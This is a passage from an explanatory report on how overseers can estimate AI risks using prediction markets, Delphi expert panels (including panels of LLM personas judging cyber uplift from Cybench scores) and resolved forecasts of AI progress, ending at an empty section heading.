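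A criminal trial in the same city could bring more clarity. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that jury selection began on December 7 for the trial of an American soldier who helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he bet about $34,000 on Maduro's fall and on American operations in Venezuela, and made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers say the information was already public. The judge left the question of whether the bets were swaps to be decided at trial, and the answer could determine three of the five charges.

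Insider trading in contracts on AI companies may be easier to prosecute than either case, because the release date of a major model has more obvious commercial consequences than the popularity of a singer. Until higher courts decide the question, an employee who trades on a secret risks being fired and perhaps prosecuted.

### Whether insiders should trade

Insiders can make prices much more accurate. If a model has failed a safety test and the company does not disclose it, staff who sell contracts that pay out on an early release will lower the price, and outsiders will learn that something has gone wrong. This helps overseers with no access to the company most. Forbidding such trades removes the people who know most, and the remaining traders may know little more than the overseer.

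Market prices are visible to everyone, including people who shouldn't have the information they reveal. Anyone watching the contracts on Maduro could have taken a sudden rise as a warning of the raid. Similarly, a jump in the price of a contract on a security breach at an AI company could alert other attackers before the company fixed the weakness. Outsiders may also stop trading if they keep losing to people who already know the answer.

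Worse, an insider may be able to profit by making their own forecast come true. At 5 cents a contract, $10,000 buys 200,000 contracts, which would pay $200,000 if the event happened (the price would rise during the buying, so the gain would be smaller). An engineer who held contracts on a release before July would have a reason to rush the safety tests, and one who had bet on a serious incident would have a reason to leave a fault unrepaired.

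Limits on stakes reduce this danger. Smart and colleagues note that PredictIt, an older American market, limited each trader to $3,500 per market as of 2025, while some newer platforms allow positions worth millions. A low limit makes sabotage and manipulation less profitable, but it also limits how much a well-informed trader can correct a wrong price. A developer could also run a play-money market among its own staff, which would keep its secrets inside the company. Staff would then have little to gain from causing an event, but managers who wanted a release could still try to move the price.

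### Distant dates and catastrophes

The outcomes that worry overseers most are often years away, and traders' money earns little until the market resolves. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains why this pulls prices towards 50%. At a price of 20 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 22% chance can buy "yes" and expect to gain 2 cents on 20, or 10%. A trader who thinks the chance is 18% must pay 80 cents for "no" and can expect to gain 2 cents on 80, or 2.5%. The first trade is more likely to be worth the wait, so low prices tend to be too high. For the same reason, high prices tend to be too low.

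For rare events the distortion can be very large. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening within five years. A "no" contract will be worth 99 cents on average when it settles. Someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere shouldn't pay more than 81 cents for it today, so "yes" could trade as high as 19 cents without giving that person a reason to bet against it. Anyone buying "yes" for profit should pay less than one cent. Between 1 and 19 cents, a fully informed investor has no reason to trade in either direction, and the price could reflect little more than the enthusiasm of a few people.

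Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on some or all of traders' positions, which should narrow this range. Few long contracts have resolved since the interest payments began, so Maresca tested the idea on simulated traders run by language models. Lengthening the contract from four days to two years distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Interest also raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. But an earlier analysis of real trades on an older exchange found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Language models may be more patient or consistent than people, so the simulation is better evidence that interest helps than that the problem is small.

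Interest can't help with bets that never pay. A person who correctly predicts human extinction will not collect, and after a lesser catastrophe the exchange might have closed or the money might be worthless. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, but a winner has only a one-in-five chance of collecting anything useful, a "yes" contract is worth about 2 cents to a buyer instead of 10. The price then understates the risk, although the cost of waiting tends to push it the other way. An overseer who saw a price of 5 cents couldn't tell how much of each error it contained.

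These objections apply much less to smaller disasters and to warning signs. A market can pay out normally after a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars, or when a model passes a dangerous-capability test by the end of the year. Someone would still have to judge what those events implied about the risk of a catastrophe, because the market price wouldn't show it.

### Prices that depend on the decision

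Overseers who want a market forecast of what will happen if they allow a model's release could use a conditional contract. The contract pays $1 if the model is released and then causes serious harm, pays nothing if it is released and does not, and refunds traders if it is not released. Its price should therefore match the probability of harm among models that are released, but this can differ greatly from the probability of harm if the overseer approved every model.

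Suppose half of all new models carry a 2% risk of serious harm and half carry a 30% risk. Developers can tell which is which from private tests, but traders can't. If developers release only the safer models, traders who bet on harm will win 2% of the time, so 2% is the correct price. Releasing every model would raise the average risk to (2% + 30%)/2, or 16%, but an overseer might wrongly conclude from the 2% price that untested models are just as safe and the tests are unnecessary.

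The price changes with the quality of the developers' screening, although the models themselves stay the same:

| Share of dangerous models that developers hold back | Correct conditional price |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Half | 11.3% |
| 80% | 6.7% |
| All | 2% |

In the third row, out of 100 models, developers release the 50 safe ones and 10 of the dangerous ones. The expected number of harmful releases is 50 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.30 = 4, or 6.7% of the 60 releases. The price is misleading even though no trader has made a mistake or tried to deceive anyone, because a release is itself evidence that the developer found the model safe.

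If the overseer promises to follow the price, the price may stop reflecting the true risk. Suppose the overseer approves any model with a price below 5%, whatever the developer's tests found. At a price of 2%, every model is released and the true risk is 16%, so traders can profit by buying. Once the price passes 5%, the overseer blocks the release and everyone gets a refund, so traders lose nothing by leaving the price at 16%, 40% or anything else above the limit. Choo and colleagues mention a similar circular problem in finance, where central banks look to bond prices for guidance while bond traders try to guess what the central banks will do.

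Refunds also make manipulation cheaper. A developer that wants approval can sell contracts on harm until the price implies a low risk. If the overseer refuses approval, the developer gets its money back. It loses money on those contracts only if the model is released and then causes harm.

Deciding some cases at random can break the link between the decision and the risk. An overseer could reasonably choose at random between two monitoring rules for a low-risk model, but could not reasonably randomize the release of models that might have a 30% chance of causing serious harm. Publishing the test results before trading starts is more practical. Traders could then tell the two kinds of model apart, would price one at 2% and the other at 30%, and would learn nothing new from a developer's decision to release. If developers hold back any results that affect their decisions, some of the distortion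 will remain.

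## Delphi panels that estimate the risks of AI systems

A prediction market needs an observable outcome to settle its contracts. Nobody can observe the probability that a criminal group succeeds because an AI model helped it, so an overseer who wants that number has to ask people who understand such attacks. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has twice asked small panels of cybersecurity experts to turn models' test scores into probabilities. A third panel, the 272 experts mentioned earlier, estimated how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to end in catastrophe within five years.

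### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's panels followed the IDEA protocol, which takes its name from its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert reads the same material and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest.
2. Discuss. The experts see one another's answers and reasons, and a facilitator leads a conversation. They try to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, but they don't have to agree.
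3. Estimate. Each expert privately answers again.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second answers by formula, most simply by taking the mean.

The fourth number, each expert's confidence in their range, affects how to interpret the other three. Suppose Fay and Gus both give 20% and 60% as their limits and 40% as their best guess, but Fay is 50% confident in her range and Gus is 90% confident in his. Fay thinks there is an even chance that the truth lies outside her range, so her answer is much more uncertain than his. In other methods, everyone gives a 90% range, which people tend to make too narrow. In IDEA, they give the range first and then state their confidence in it.

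### From a hacking test to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises on which developers test their models. Cybench measures each exercise's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five exercises, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to suppose that it was the hardest exercise a model could solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group using that model would be to succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. They told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied for another study.

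Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, and seven took part to the end. The researchers then discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two separate groups during a two-hour workshop. They had 15 minutes for each exercise, including only five for discussion. They gave a single probability each time instead of IDEA's four numbers, so the study didn't record how sure each expert was.

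The averages below cover the five people who have published answers to all five exercises, three in group A and two in group B.

| Hardest exercise the model can solve (fastest human team) | Group A, before → after discussion | Group B, before → after discussion | All five, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 31% → 28% | 25% → 26% | 27% |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 44% → 42% | 29% → 28% | 36% |
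| Unbreakable (123 minutes) | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (244 minutes) | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF (330 minutes) | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of late 2024 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

For the exercise in the bottom row, every member of group A ended at 70% or more and both members of group B ended at 38%, so nobody's final estimate was the 58% shown. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once, and few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Both groups had the same test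 results but interpreted them differently, so more exercises of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend "uplift studies", which measure how much better people do a realistic task when they have the model's help.

Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but not between the groups. On the fourth exercise, group A's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. From the second exercise onwards, even the "first" estimates came from people who had already talked to each other. Before the final discussion, one member of group B noted that earlier conversation had shifted their attention from how hard an exercise was to how realistic it was. The panel therefore provides closer to two independent opinions than five.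 If the organisers had run only one group, they might have mistaken its agreement for agreement across the field.

The experts also saw the exercises in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they had felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. That can't fully explain their estimates, because group A's average fell slightly from Network Tools to Unbreakable, even though Unbreakable took the human team about three times as long. One member explained that Unbreakable looked more tedious than creative.

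### Nine models of cybercrime

The malware question covers one step of one kind of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from simple phishing to espionage by a major state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each successful attempt does. An attacker has to get through every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one. Small improvements at each step can therefore have a large combined effect. If an attack has six steps and AI raises the chance of passing each from 70% to 80%, the chance of completing all six rises from 12% to 26%.

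Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 people to recruit a panel of nine. Each panelist had to consider ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving IDEA's four numbers and their reasons for each of the 50 combinations, and then repeat the process after an online workshop run by superforecasters. The researchers estimated that such a study takes weeks or months.

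The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 100%. A few answers suggest inattention. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of capability. Experts also didn't reliably give wider ranges when they disagreed with the rest of the panel. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance of their best guess from the group's mean averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

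*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026; not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiments) reports that the spread of this panel's estimates fell by about a quarter between rounds. Yet fewer than 1% of the experts' written reasons mentioned the panel's average or the feedback. The experts moved towards the group without writing that they had, so written reasons can't show how much of the agreement came from evidence.

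When the researchers combined the estimates, they kept each expert's answers together instead of averaging each factor separately. Suppose Fay expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and Gus expects 100 with a 50% chance. Fay's answers imply one successful attack and Gus's imply 50, for an average of 25.5. Averaging the factors first would give 55 attacks with a 30% chance of success, or 16.5 successful attacks. That method loses the information that Gus, who expects more attacks, also expects a larger share of them to succeed.

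For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of that decrease is probably an artefact, because the baseline included a small chance of enormous losses, which greatly raises the mean, and the language model tended to replace this lopsided range with a narrower, more even one. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer them so that other experts can identify the ones they dispute.

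### 272 experts on 24 risks

The 272-expert study recruited broadly and ran three rounds of an online survey between September and November 2025. Its organisers invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other participants presumably came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About four-fifths were from North America or Europe, and only 4% worked for a leading AI company. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

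Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so some estimates rest on far fewer than 272 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

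| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

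Eighteen of the 24 risks reached 10% under business as usual. With precautions, five of those 18 stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

In the later rounds, participants saw how others had answered and read their comments, and some reconsidered. One concluded that market incentives had failed to fix AI that works worse for some groups of people, and raised governments' share of responsibility for the problem. But the survey automatically filled in each person's earlier answers, so an unchanged answer may reflect a settled opinion or only a lack of time to revise it.

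### What a figure of 21.5% means

The organisers warn that these averages summarise the panel's beliefs under a particular set of definitions and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95% intervals show only how much the average might have differed with another draw of similar experts, so they don't account for errors that most experts share.

The estimates depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something harder to count, such as a worldwide loss of privacy. Equating a million deaths with $100 billion values each death at $100,000, while American regulators typically use around $10 million or more. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach. SaferAI's researchers cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the true figure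 is $300 billion, or $1.5 trillion over five years, AI would need to add only 7% to pass the threshold. Someone who reasoned this way might find the 21% estimate rather low. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial run because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. But the next level down still ended at $10 billion, so a participant who expected losses of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

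Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose eight of ten experts give a catastrophe a 5% chance and the other two give it 85%. The mean is 21%, close to the figure for dangerous capabilities, though most of the group believes the risk is about a quarter of that. The real panel also disagreed most about the extremes. A mean is a reasonable choice if the two worried experts might know something, but an overseer should also see the individual answers, because general agreement on 21% calls for different next steps than strong alarm among a few experts.

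The organisers note that people who study a risk may have chosen it because it worries them, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. The order of the risks changed when the organisers asked everyone on the panel to name their top three concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in those answers but only twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings, so in that case the specialists were less worried than the panel as a whole.

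The organisers didn't ask about the combined probability, and readers can't calculate it from the separate estimates. The categories overlap (an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons), and the same event could set off several catastrophes. If 18 catastrophes were instead independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%.

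Participants thought precautions would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by nearly half. This comparison between the two scenarios is probably more reliable than either estimate alone, because the same people used the same definitions for both, and a badly placed threshold should distort both estimates in the same direction. But the comparison is weakened by the survey's deliberately vague description of "pragmatic" precautions, which may have led participants to picture quite different policies.

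### Checking a panel that has no answer key

Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he set out in 1991, weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, such that the truth should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true answers should therefore fall into the four resulting intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The model measures the departure from this pattern as

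*D = 2n Σ s ln(s/p)*

where *n* is the number of seed questions, *p* is the expected proportion in an interval, *s* is the actual proportion, and the sum runs over the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance (calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). Experts also get an information score, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. Their weight is the product of the two scores, and an organiser can give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off.

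Suppose Fay and Gus answer 20 seed questions. Gus's ranges are narrower, but the truth falls outside them three times as often.

| | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| *D* | 0 | 6.1 |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of the weight | 83% | 17% |

If Fay then puts a risk at 20% on average and Gus puts it at 50%, equal weighting gives 35%. Performance weighting gives 25%, because Gus's overconfidence lowers his weight more than his precision raises it.

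None of the AI panels described here weighted its members this way. It would be hard to find seed questions that test the right skill. An organiser could ask how the next model will score on Cybench, or how many ransomware attacks the authorities will report next quarter, but groups A and B could both predict those numbers perfectly and still disagree about how much a model helps criminals. Seed questions would still be useful for identifying people who are overconfident in general.

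Another check is whether a panel's estimates respond to evidence. A panel that gives the same estimate for a weak model and a strong one isn't using the test results. Murray and colleagues' two groups both pass, though between the easiest exercise and the hardest, group A's average rose by 44 points and group B's by only 12 or 13. The check doesn't show whether a panel reacts by the right amount. Shuffling the order of the exercises would make it stricter, because people couldn't pass just by adding a few points each time.

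Organisers can also run separate panels and compare them. Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two groups' estimates are 34 points apart, at least one must be wrong by 17 points or more. When panels from a small field agree, their answers aren't independent, because the panels share sources and sometimes members. At least three people whom Murray and colleagues list as participants are co-authors of the later SaferAI study, and one was a co-author of the paper that reported the workshop. Such overlap isn't improper when so few people have the expertise.

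### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts. They gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and collected their estimates and reasons. Another copy summarised the answers, and the five then revised their own.

In their first test, which had known answers, the models had to predict how well an AI agent had scored on each of three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply guessing the other agents' mean score. The predictions also responded to evidence. On two of the benchmarks, the predictions had no useful relation to the actual scores when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, but had a correlation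 above 0.9 with them when the names were revealed.

This is a real but narrow achievement. The test used a single round, so it can't show whether the Delphi procedure helped. The task was also more like filling a gap in a table than judging a danger. The hard part of Murray and colleagues' question was relating benchmark scores to real attacks, and in this test the models only predicted the scores. Their ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

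Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the human studies with language models. On the malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from group A by 5 points on average, and Opus 4.1 by about 13. The two human groups differed from each other by nearly 17. The models may have taken the difficulty labels at face value, so their answers may not add independent support for group A's estimates. On Unbreakable, which the human experts thought was easier than its solving time suggested, the models gave 51% to 61% and the humans 30% to 39%.

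On the ransomware scenario, the models' estimates were close to the human panel's for probabilities but not for quantities. The scenario had 10 groups of attackers without AI. With the most capable AI, the median estimate was 30 groups for the human panel, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. Both models listed the same obstacles for attackers, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, so their written reasons don't explain why Opus 4.1's estimate was more than six times GPT-5.1's.

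In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated risk if the human panel was right. Its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower than the experts', and these differences multiply, so halving each of three factors reduces the total to an eighth. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

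Giving one model several personas doesn't create a diverse panel. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 points per task, compared with 4.8 points for the same persona on different models. After reading the summary, the personas on one model differed by only 0.5 points, but the difference between models hardly changed. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread within a panel.

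An overseer who used such a panel to decide whether to release an AI model would be relying on one AI system to assess another. If both came from the same developer, their training might well have the same gaps.

The main advantage of using language models as panelists is their low cost. Repeating the malware study with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. An overseer could therefore rerun a panel whenever a new test result arrived. Lorenz and Fritz did this with an assessment of sea-level rise originally made by human specialists, and adding observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's middle estimates by 11% to 28%. An overseer could also test a questionnaire on language models before giving it to experts. For now, these uses seem more defensible than basing a release decision on the models' estimates.

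### How an organiser can tilt the answer

The choice of panel alone could have changed the malware estimate substantially. For the hardest exercise, the estimate would have been about 72% if everyone at the workshop had thought like group A, and 38% if everyone had thought like group B. When opinion is split, the estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. The five final answers on that exercise have a mean of 58% and a median of 70%, so an organiser should choose which to use before seeing the answers.

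The risk estimate also depends on how the question is worded. Murray and colleagues asked about a criminal group that already had full access to the model's abilities. Suppose safeguards would stop half of all groups from getting that access, leaving those groups with the baseline 25% chance of success. The average chance of success would then fall from 58% to about 42%. A developer could quote 42% and a critic 58%, and both would be reporting the same panel correctly. The 25% baseline may also have influenced the answers. Group B's estimates never moved more than 13 points from it, and a panel that started from 10% might well have given lower estimates.

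The summary between rounds is the least visible place to interfere, and it can do damage even when nobody intends any. Lorenz and Fritz found an example in a ransomware question that asked for the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount when a victim pays, but four of the five Opus 4.1 panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth read it correctly and answered $575,000. The summary then reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the others. The fifth panellist concluded that it was an outlier and cut its answer to $275,000.

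Every statement in that summary was true, but it reported how far the fifth panellist's estimate was from the group's without mentioning that this panellist had read the question differently. On the GPT-5.1 panel, the only panellist to read the question correctly worked out why the others' estimates were lower and kept its own. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten panellists' first estimates were within 6% of $550,000.

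Summaries can also sway human panels. The 272-expert study showed participants AI-written summaries of one another's comments, including one that described scepticism as dominating the discussion of whether pragmatic precautions would be enough. Nothing suggests that this summary was unfair, and participants could open the full comments underneath, but they learned which way the group leaned before reading any of the arguments. An organiser can reduce the risk by letting anyone with an unusual estimate check how the summary presents their reasoning. With a large panel, two people could write separate summaries for randomly chosen halves, and if the halves' estimates then diverge, the summaries are influencing them.

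## How well forecasters and experts predicted AI progress

Many forecasts of how fast AI will improve have now resolved, and most were too low, including those made by people selected for their accuracy. These forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. For example, one panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and we may never find out whether that estimate was right.

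The oldest large set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest experts on one of these subjects.

### Four months of argument

Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and forecast again after a discussion. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone gave new individual forecasts after a second discussion. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts. It also rewarded written reasons that made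 other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that discussion did not materially change either group's views. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

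Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for support for what they already believed, because decades would pass before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Bias may not be the only reason participants kept disagreeing. If two people expect much the same events until 2030 and disagree only about what follows, neither can point to anything that should change the other's mind.

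### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had placed on what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
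| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who underestimated that was likely to get all of them wrong, and it is fairer to count the errors as one large mistake than as four.

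Both groups made the same error, so combining their forecasts couldn't remove it. The average forecast still gives the outcomes a probability of only 17%. Months of debate didn't help either. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both groups were arguing from the same short record of what language models could do.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on the tournament's climate technology questions, so their better results on AI do not show that experts forecast technology better than generalists. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster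 progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so people's errors must have partly cancelled out on most questions.

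Even so, the median forecast did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat that rule or one that assumed nothing would change. The questions favoured such rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a trend line takes almost no effort to produce, and an overseer who commissions a panel on AI progress should compare the panel's forecasts with one.

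The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on the distant future to trust. However, the most and least accurate forecasters held similar views on the risks up to 2100, and all the correlations between accuracy and those views were close to zero. Luck has a large effect on a score based on 38 questions, which makes any real link harder to find. Experts predicted AI benchmarks more accurately, but these results don't support concluding that they are therefore right about extinction.

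### Asking the same panel again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of the November and December 2025 survey. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030.

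A reader of the institute's post noted that the test then had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Before GPT-5.2, no model had solved more than one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. Scores on such a short test will fluctuate, but by either count AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast five years early. Forecasts also varied considerably around the median, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

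METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the longest software tasks that the best AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to both forecasts.

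The panel has raised its expectations of AI's importance. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

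The gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Months of argument in the 2022 tournament had narrowed disagreement much less. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but new evidence about AI may persuade people when other people's arguments don't.

Repeated surveys can also reveal bias in forecasts before the outcomes are known. If forecasters are using all their evidence, their next revision should be unpredictable, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. A single upward shift is weak evidence of bias, but if LEAP's forecasts rise in wave after wave, an overseer has good reason to think the current ones are still too low.

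### How general the underestimate was

Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
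| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most of the panel | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem, such as one of the famous Millennium Prize problems, by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

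Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he read test scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it doubles the score, so an equal improvement from 10% would reach nearly 20%, not 12%. Working in odds makes this easier to see and prevents forecasts above 100%. Doubling the odds raises a score of 2% to about 4%, 10% to 18% and 50% to 67%.

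Todd's tally is limited because he chose which forecasts to include and because one surge in AI's abilities caused most of the misses, much as in the 2022 tournament. The forecasters were more accurate about AI's effects on the wider world. Most of them expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's own median forecast for the AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, looks too high.

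Some groups also came much closer on abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of forecasts for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, the set of hacking exercises used in the malware study, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Progress has so far been slower than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities in their scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

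The 2022 forecasts of AI progress were far too low, but many forecasters have since changed their methods. An overseer shouldn't add a fixed amount to every forecast, because a correction based on the old errors could easily overshoot.

### Paying people to predict one another

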